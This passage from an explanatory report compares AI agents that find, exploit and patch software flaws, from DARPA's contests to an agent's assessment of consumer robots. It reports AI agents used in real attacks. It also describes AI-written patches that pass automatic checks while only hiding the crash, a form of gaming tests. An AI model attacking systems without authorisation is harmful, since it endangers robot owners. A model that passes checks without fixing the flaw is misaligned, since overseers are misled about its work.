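The contest results may become more relevant as robots become more secure. If a maker added access checks, protected its passwords, encrypted its traffic and signed its updates, the flaws in the first four rows of the table would largely disappear. The remaining flaws would include mistakes in the code that reads Bluetooth messages, maps and uploaded files. These mistakes are much closer to what DARPA's machines looked for. Laflamme's attack on the Unitree G1, which got past one modern defence to reach a buffer overflow, may be an early example of what testers will find in more secure robots.

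Neither the 24% share from 2016 nor the 86% share from 2025 is a forecast for a well-protected robot. The 2016 machines worked under conditions closer to a robot tester's, but their methods are ten years old. The 2025 systems used newer methods on an easier task. The true share could also fall outside this range, for example below 24% if crashes in the firmware are hard to detect.

The contests give a better idea of which flaws would stay hidden longest. No system in 2025 found the flaws behind encryption, and much of the code in a robot that encrypts its messages would sit behind the same sort of barrier. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting language models check the calculations involved with a tool. Current agents can do that routinely, so encryption may already be less of an obstacle.

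DARPA's unscored challenges for FreeRTOS and lwIP would be a convenient starting point for a direct test. If someone wrote the missing harnesses and planted a known set of flaws, including some missing access checks, they could measure the share that current agents find in the kind of software that runs on a robot's smaller chips. A robot maker could go further by giving an agent an old version of its firmware and counting how many of the since-fixed flaws the agent finds.

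## Does the time needed to produce an exploit carry over to robots?

CAI, the agent from Alias Robotics, needed about seven hours to examine three consumer robots. In 2011, AEG took an average of just under two minutes per exploit. The two measurements started and ended at different points in the work, so they don't show that machines have become slower.

### Three clocks

People use "time to exploit" for at least three measures. Running time is how long a tool takes to produce an exploit after someone gives it a program. AEG's seconds and minutes are running times, and so are Mayhem's in 2012, although Mayhem started from inputs that already crashed the programs. Patch-to-exploit time runs from the release of a fix to an exploit that works on copies that haven't been updated. The times reported for the 2008 system cover only the computer's part of this. Publication-to-attack time runs from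 when a flaw becomes public to when someone uses it against real victims. Tests of the early systems couldn't measure it because it depends on what attackers choose to do.

DARPA's comparison with "the usual months" used yet another measure of time, which included periods when nobody was looking for the flaw. F5 (2016), a network security company, cites a DARPA estimate that security professionals took an average of 312 days to discover a flaw.

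Running times also look short because they leave out the hard cases. Brumley and colleagues noticed that their solver either finished within a few minutes or did not finish in any reasonable time. A longer search does not always help, either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that Google's Big Sleep agent found but 150 processor-hours of fuzzing missed.

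In the slowest of the 2008 tests, comparing the old and new versions took 372 of the 378 seconds. The fastest test took 28 seconds and targeted the web-server flaw that exposed hidden files, which involved no memory corruption. Brumley and colleagues compared these times with how quickly patches spread. Among computers that used Windows Update, 80% took up to about 24 hours to check for a new patch, so an attacker who received it early could have most of a day to attack computers that didn't have it yet.

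A robot maker's update creates the same opportunity if someone can get both the old and the new firmware. A fix on the maker's server, such as the ownership check that Unitree added, does not create this opportunity because it protects every robot at once.

### The first 40 minutes of the 2016 final

The Cyber Grand Challenge final began at 16:00:45 UTC. According to the referees' notes in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016), every machine had made at least one successful attack by round 5, and the contest was in round 6 by 16:41. All seven machines therefore had an accepted proof of vulnerability within about 40 minutes, and some may have needed much less time.

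This was the time to a first success on whichever service was easiest for a machine, not on a typical service, and the machine could have copied a rival's attack. Of the 82 services, 62 left the contest without any machine exploiting them, so they have no exploit time. DARPA offers the machines' submissions and scores for download, and someone could use them to calculate the time for each of the other 20.

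The log also shows that an exploit can arrive too late to be useful. In round 67, Mayhem's builders told the referees that it should have been attacking every rival in every round but apparently wasn't. The referees found that Mayhem was still submitting attacks, but its last 300 rejected ones were all for services no longer in play, including one that had left the contest in round 51. The referees found no fault in their own equipment, and the teams voted against letting Mayhem restart.

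Jordan Wiens, who helped analyse the final, gives the best example of machine speed in the mailing-list thread *DARPA CGC Recap*. One machine attacked a service through a stack overflow, and its rival installed a patch that blocked the attack. The attacker changed its exploit to get around the patch, and the defender blocked the new version with a network filter. Wiens says the exchange took less time than very good experts would have needed to produce their first exploit, at least under stress and with unfamiliar tools. He adds that nobody knows why the machines acted as they did. The patch was part of a standard set that the defending team applied to some programs, so the machines may have been reacting to each other less than it seems.

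### Seven hours, 33 hours and "months"

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI took about seven hours in total to assess the three consumer robots. They add that three agents working in parallel could have finished in about three hours, presumably with one robot each. If so, the longest assessment took about three hours and the other two took about four hours combined, so CAI spent roughly one to three hours on each robot. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same work, nearly five times CAI's total.

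The outside team's assessment of the exoskeleton, which took about five hours, is the only human time in the comparison presented as a real exercise rather than an estimate. CAI was between 1.7 and 5 times as fast on that robot. The 33-hour estimate for all three robots averages 11 hours each, so either the exoskeleton was much quicker to assess than the other two or the estimate is too high. If five hours were typical, people would need 15 hours for all three, and CAI would be only about twice as fast. But the outside team may have had several members, so its assessment may have taken more than five person-hours.

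Neither human figure supports the paper's claim that the 38 vulnerabilities "would have previously required months of specialized security research". Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours, which would make CAI about 45 times as fast as an expert. Elsewhere, the researchers compare CAI's work with what a team of specialists does in a working week. One of them also wrote an article about the study for IOActive that refers at different points to days, weeks and months of human work.

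"Months" might be fair for someone who first had to learn about Bluetooth, firmware and ROS 2. The IOActive article argues that AI reduces the expertise a tester needs, but the study did not measure how long anyone took to learn these subjects. "Months" also fits some robots better than others. Laflamme spent about three months on the Unitree G1, which had at least one modern defence against memory corruption.

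People can also hack robots quickly. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that a team at the security company Darknavy took control of a commercial four-legged robot in an hour. That time covers only the work up to gaining control, while CAI's time runs until it had confirmed most of the flaws on its list. The table shows how much these ways of measuring time differ.

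| Result | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 system, five Windows flaws | Tool has the old and patched versions | An input breaks a safety rule | 28 seconds to 6 minutes |
| AEG, 16 exploits | Tool receives the program | A shell opens | 1.2 seconds to 21 minutes |
| 2016 final, seven machines | Contest begins | Each machine's first accepted proof | Up to 40 minutes |
| Darknavy, one four-legged robot | Testing begins | Team controls the robot | 1 hour |
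| Outside team, exoskeleton | Assessment begins | Results similar to CAI's | About 5 hours |
| CAI, three robots | Active analysis begins | CAI has confirmed most of the flaws | About 7 hours in total |

### What the robot clock leaves out

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only active analysis time, and they warn that their approximate durations "do not represent controlled measurements". The seven hours therefore exclude buying the robots, waiting for delivery, charging them and setting up their apps. They also exclude building CAI and any time spent confirming the last few flaws.

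The paper's most important omission is how many hours the operators worked. If a specialist watched CAI for all seven hours, CAI cut the specialist's time from 33 hours to seven. If the specialist could do something else and return only when CAI needed help, the saving was much larger.

AEG's times similarly exclude the work of writing stand-ins for about 70 operating-system functions. Those stand-ins could be reused on the next program, whereas a tester has to buy and set up each new model of robot. An attacker can spread that cost over many victims. For example, buying one Hookii lawnmower was enough to reach 267 of them.

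### When finding a flaw is also exploiting it

Exploiting a memory corruption flaw is a separate job from finding it and can take much longer, as shown by the many crashes that Mechanical Phish found but did not exploit. When a robot lacks a password check, one harmless command from a stranger's phone can be enough to both find and exploit the flaw. The IOActive article says an AI agent identifies such missing controls "in minutes".

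Most of the work comes before finding the vulnerability. CAI had to reverse-engineer the window cleaner's app and work out its message format before it could send the robot a command. Time to exploit therefore mainly measures how long a tester takes to understand the robot's communications, which depends partly on the maker. The window cleaner's maker had not obfuscated the app's code, which made this step easier.

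Some design flaws still take work to exploit after they are found. The window cleaner's update service accepted harmless test data, but an attacker would have to write altered firmware that runs on the robot. CAI had to chain several weaknesses to get from one lawnmower to the maker's server and the rest of the fleet. The IOActive article estimates that a team would have needed days to map that route in 2017.

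The study doesn't show how long it takes to produce a memory-corruption exploit, because CAI didn't produce one. The closest figure for a robot is the three months Laflamme spent on the G1, but that time also included work on other kinds of flaws and a test of whether the attack could spread.

There are therefore no exploit times for consumer robots to compare directly with the seconds and minutes of 2011 and 2016. Exploiting memory corruption in a robot's smaller chips would probably take longer, because a tester has to work with slow hardware and may not see a crash. But today's agents can work in stages, which the older tools could not do, so a current agent might need less time than those tools would have on the same robot.

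### From publication to attack

Recent evidence suggests that the time between a flaw's publication and its use in attacks is shrinking, but doesn't give that time in days. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, writes that the window between the disclosure of a flaw and its active exploitation "continues to narrow". In another article, the firm cites Verizon's report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of cases, up from 20% the year before. That share of breaches could have risen because attackers are faster, because they have more flaws to choose from or because stolen passwords have become less useful.

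Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also described a change in speed. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, NCSC officials said they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because attacks can rise markedly but still more slowly than the number of newly found flaws.

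Johnson (2026) reports in the CyberScoop article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that none of the vulnerabilities or attacks the NCSC saw was novel. The attackers used known weaknesses that organisations should have patched sooner. Martin (2026) quotes the officials in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability". The attacks did, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

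Faster attacks of this sort do not necessarily shorten the average time from a flaw's publication to an attack, and could even lengthen it. If an agent takes an hour to break into a neglected server through a flaw published five years ago, the case counts as five years in that average.

Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, based on an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without suggesting where to look. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. That time covers both discovery and exploitation on a live target, so it is a better comparison for CAI's hours than AEG's seconds are, although the target was an organisation's computer system rather than a robot.

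Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports an even shorter time of 31 seconds for the agent in a ransomware attack called JadePuffer to rewrite its exploit code. This was the time to revise an exploit during an attack, not to find a flaw and exploit it from scratch. Despite its speed, the agent may have been unreliable, as it possibly invented the bitcoin address for the ransom.

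Neither case involved an especially advanced attack. The NCSC had earlier judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. The Argentine attacker seems to have given the agent very little guidance, but that case involved a simple database flaw, so it is a weak test of the forecast.

Statistics like these usually rely on catalogues of published flaws, so they would probably miss most robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request catalogue entries for their 38 vulnerabilities, so those flaws have no starting date for measuring the time from a catalogue entry to the first attack.

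### Attacks on robots in people's homes

The clearest case of malicious attacks on consumer robots is the 2024 hijackings of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, which went on until the owners pulled the plug, according to Activant Capital, an investment firm. There is no sign that AI was involved in these attacks, and they took place about a year before AI agents first found and confirmed real flaws without human help.

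Most other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes how Andreas Makris controlled mowers from Germany and nearly ran over a journalist in the United States. The OECD lists the case as an AI incident because the mowers count as AI systems, so the listing is not evidence that AI helped Makris.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported another case involving Sammy Azdoufal, who had earlier gained access to thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners. This time he could access 13 million conversations between people and their robots.

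Someone may have broken into Hookii's message server before the lawnmower study. CAI found that an outside computer had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't identify who was using it, and it could instead have been another researcher or someone with the company's permission.

Modern Robotics judged on 4 December 2026 that the practical risk to most British households was small. If so, the time needed to produce an exploit probably doesn't limit attacks on home robots, since many of their flaws take only minutes to use. Criminals may see little profit in such attacks. But the public record is more likely to include attacks that owners notice. The Ecovacs owners knew about the hijackings because they heard shouting from their vacuum cleaners, whereas someone who quietly watched through a robot's camera might never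 be noticed.

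## Does automatic repair carry over to robots?

DARPA held the 2016 contest to advance automatic defence. Each machine had to find flaws and rewrite the vulnerable programs so that attacks stopped working and ordinary users noticed no difference.

### Two ways to rewrite a program

The machines had no source code, so they had to change the compiled programs directly. They could make a targeted fix, such as adding the missing check to the game that never checks the length of a monster's new name. They could also apply general hardening, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. One form, control-flow integrity, checks where the program is about to jump and stops it if the programmer did not intend that destination. A long name could still overwrite the return address, but the attacker would not gain control.

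A machine can harden a program without first finding a flaw in it, but the extra checks take time and memory. Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring, wanted targeted fixes, so they used the availability score to discourage hardening. The score fell quickly when a program exceeded the permitted 5% of extra time or memory.

Suppose a patch cut a service's availability to 0.9. If nobody attacked the service, it would earn 180 points a round instead of 200. An average service was in play for 17 rounds, so the patched service would lose 200 points in the round it was offline and 20 in each of the other 16, a total of 520 out of 3,400. An unpatched service that a rival exploited every round would earn only 100 points a round, so even a slow patch was worth having once installed, as long as availability stayed above 0.5.

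Several teams avoided this penalty by removing padding from the programs. The organisers had added a PDF file and a calculation that used it to their very small programs, so that a modest patch would not look like a huge proportional increase. The teams used the time and memory they saved for hardening, and many of the patched programs used less time or memory than the originals. A robot maker can't count on a motor controller having that much unnecessary code or data to remove.

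Some machines also handled their patches badly. One kept patches that had reduced availability to zero, because its builders had removed, at the last minute, the code that responded to availability feedback. Another withdrew patches that worked perfectly, because an unrelated service was using up the processor and made them look slow. The same mistake could happen on a robot, where many programs share a small computer.

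Xandra, which came second overall and first for security, is the best example of how many points good defence could earn. By Davidson's figures, defence added only about 0.6% of its total score, and a machine that did nothing would have scored only slightly less.

Price and colleagues conclude that the machines would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack. Waiting for an attack would be a poor strategy for a robot maker, because an attack on an exoskeleton could injure someone, while teams in the contest only lost points.

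### Forty-three patches in 2025

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had the source code, so they could edit a program much as its developers would. DARPA announced that they patched 43 flaws, in an average of 45 minutes. That was 61% of the 70 flaws DARPA first counted, or 68% of the corrected total of 63.

In most systems, a language model read the crash report, looked for the cause and changed the code. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the input that had crashed it and usually ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the result and tried again. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so it had to block more than the one input its author had found.

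A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, which was built for writing security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and received a crashing input for every flaw. Two reviewers then examined the patches that had passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on manual review | Correct |
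|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval fixed fewer flaws than the other agent, but the automatic checks alone would have ranked it higher. Some of the wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but made the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. Running the language model for both agents cost about $340 in total, and the manual review took two person-weeks.

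Together, the agents correctly patched 36 flaws. The contest systems failed on nine of these but fixed 16 others, for a total of 43, which matches DARPA's figure. The share of correct patches varied widely among the contest systems. It was about 84% for Team Atlanta, 79% for Trail of Bits, 32% for Theori and 23% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Shellphish submitted no wrong patches. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched also helped.

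The contest systems did worse on the previously unknown flaws they found in real projects, patching 12 of 25 (48%). Newer models would probably write better patches, but an automatic check still can't detect a mistake that nobody has written a test for.

A robot maker has its own source code, so its position is closer to that of the 2025 systems than an outside tester's is. If an agent found an overflow in the code that reads Bluetooth messages, it could probably write a reasonable fix within an hour or so. Missing protections are harder to fix. Just as a patch can block only one route to a flaw, an agent could block one command on the exoskeleton, leave the other 176 open, and still pass the obvious test, which is to repeat the stranger's command and see whether the robot ignores it.

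### From a patch to a robot in someone's home

In the 2016 contest, each machine installed its own patches. Usually only the maker can do this for a consumer robot, even if an outsider has written a good fix. This restriction makes sense because a patch can hide a back door. Price and colleagues report that several teams put back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied them. A robot that accepted patches from strangers would face the same risk, so a maker should sign its updates and the robot should reject any others. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner don't check for a signature, and the update that adds this check would have to travel over the unprotected channel.

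The update also has to reach the robot. The window cleaner goes online only through the owner's phone, so it might never receive a fix if the owner has stopped using the app.

Changes to the software that controls motors need safety testing as well. In the 2016 final, a hardened program that crashed under attack counted as secure unless the attacker controlled the crash. A similar crash could stop an exoskeleton suddenly and make its wearer stumble, or turn off the suction that holds a window-cleaning robot to the glass. Neither contest tested patches for physical effects like these.

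Adding a missing password check requires a redesign. Fixing an overflow may take one extra line of code, but a Bluetooth login requires the robot and the app to share a secret. The owner needs a way to set it up, perhaps by pressing a button on the robot, and a way to get access with a new phone or after buying the robot second-hand. The maker also has to update the app and the robot together, or owners with an old app will be locked out. An agent could write much of this code, but the maker has to decide who should be allowed to control the robot.

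Some robot flaws can be fixed without updating the robot. The table sorts the main design flaws that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported, and the DJI flaw, by where each would have to be fixed.

| Flaw | Where the fix goes | Fixable at once on the maker's systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower: default administrator password on the message server | Server | Yes |
| Lawnmower: company database exposed to the internet | Server | Yes |
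| Exoskeleton: owners' data given to anyone with a device number | Server | Yes |
| Exoskeleton: exposed login for the support mailbox | Mail system | Yes |
| DJI vacuum cleaner: one owner's token accepted for other robots | Server | Yes |
| Lawnmower: one login shared by every mower | Server and robot | Partly |
| Lawnmower: unencrypted traffic | Server and robot | No |
| Lawnmower: debugging service without a password | Robot | No |
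| Exoskeleton and window cleaner: Bluetooth commands accepted from strangers | Robot and app | No |
| Exoskeleton and window cleaner: unsigned updates | Robot | No |

The shared login is hard to fix because changing it alone would disconnect every mower from the server. Hookii could probably stop that login from sending commands to other mowers while it prepared an update that gave each mower its own login.

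A maker can fix some flaws on its own systems, including those that expose the most people, because one server may control a whole fleet or hold every customer's data. Most of the flaws it can't fix there require an attacker to be within Bluetooth range of the robot or on the same network. The maker could therefore remove much of the danger quickly without changing the robots themselves.

### How the makers responded

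DJI's response is the best-documented example of a server fix. The company told Popular Science (*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*) that it had found the flaw in an internal review in late January 2026. It released patches on 8 and 10 February, and owners didn't have to do anything. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI adds that two outside researchers reported the same flaw and that it found no evidence of misuse of customers' data.

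DJI's first patch didn't reach all of its servers. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, DJI told The Verge it had fixed the flaw, and shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuum cleaners were still sending him data. He also said he had found at least two more flaws, one of which let users watch their own robot's camera without entering the PIN. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that DJI had fixed the main flaw but that other problems remained. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reported that DJI had fixed the PIN flaw by late February and that it paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery.

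A fix that needed no action from owners still took DJI about two weeks from discovery, and the smaller PIN flaw took longer. The average in the 2025 contest was 45 minutes, but the contest systems didn't have to deploy their patches on a live service, as DJI did.

Even good patches from an agent are of little use if the robot's maker won't read vulnerability reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers in their study. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers don't describe any reply from the makers of the lawnmower and the window cleaner.

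The researchers see Hypershell's refusal as part of a pattern among East Asian makers, who in their experience often ignore or decline reports from abroad. DJI and Unitree, which are also Chinese, don't fit this pattern. DJI says that more than 300 researchers have sent it reports since it began paying for them nearly a decade ago, and Unitree fixed its server before Laflamme published his attack. A company's policy seems to matter more than where it is based.

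### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix flaws, but so far it only requires them to report some. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability in a product sold in the EU has had to send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must also report severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the online platform for these reports, which was live by mid-September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform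 for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

The reporting duty covers robots bought before September, but its definition of active exploitation is narrow. The law's text on EUR-Lex requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. If strangers hijacked a fleet of vacuum cleaners as they did in 2024, the maker would have to report it. A researcher's discovery doesn't count as active exploitation, so the 38 flaws CAI reported would not trigger the duty by themselves. The unidentified computer that downloaded data from Hookii's server might have triggered it, but only if Hookii had learned after the law took effect that the computer belonged to an attacker.

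Many more requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, explains that products will then have to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings and protect the data they store and send. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Authorities will be able to withdraw products from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Importers and distributors will also have duties, which matters for robots made outside the EU.

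Makers must also have a policy for handling vulnerability reports, according to the copy of the law in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*. Hypershell probably couldn't comply if it kept refusing all outside reports. But these requirements apply to products placed on the market from December 2027, so someone who bought a robot in 2026 can't rely on them to get it repaired.

Makers may also be able to meet the rules on paper without making their robots secure. Most will be allowed to assess their own products. Even independent certification has limits. DJI says its vacuum cleaner already met a European security standard for connected consumer products and held two other security certifications, but none of these prevented the flaw in the company's servers. The certifiers may have missed the flaw because they concentrated on the robot itself.

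A ban on *known* vulnerabilities could also discourage makers from looking for new ones. The law partly addresses this by requiring every maker to assess its product's security risks. Cheap AI agents may also help, because outsiders can use them to find obvious flaws and report them to the maker, who then can't easily claim ignorance.

### Agents on the defenders' side

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend that makers test their robots with AI before selling them. The case for this is strong because a maker has the source code, as many robots as it needs and permission to attack its own servers, all of which outside testers usually lack. CAI examined three robots in about seven hours, starting with only their product names, so a maker's own agent should be able to find at least the same missing checks.

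Testing before sale also avoids most of the obstacles to repair. Redesigning the Bluetooth login is much easier when no customer has an old version of the app, and there are no updates to deliver to robots in people's homes. The maker can keep the agent's tests and run them on each new version of the firmware. These tests might check that a stranger's phone can't start the motors and that one customer's token doesn't give access to another customer's robot.

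There is little direct evidence from robots, since the published tests of agents on them come from outsiders. DJI says an internal review found the flaw in its robot, but this was after the robot went on sale, and DJI doesn't mention using an agent. The better evidence comes from ordinary software. The 2025 contest systems patched 12 real, previously unknown flaws, and the companies that used Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed. These results support the claim that agents help organisations that want to find and fix their flaws. They are weaker evidence for makers that shipped robots with no login, because a person with a phone could have found that problem in minutes. Those makers seem to have lacked motivation more than tools, and the threat of a fine might change that.

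Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also propose defensive agents that would write and install patches on robots without human help, such as turning on encryption or replacing a shared password. They haven't tested this, and their company sells protection for robots. On present evidence it would be risky, because even Team Atlanta, which won the 2025 contest, got about one patch in six wrong. If a patch changed a mower's password without updating the server, the mower would lose its connection to the company that could repair it. An agent could avoid that danger by drafting patches for the maker's engineers to review and test on a real robot, but the engineers' time would limit how many flaws the maker could fix.
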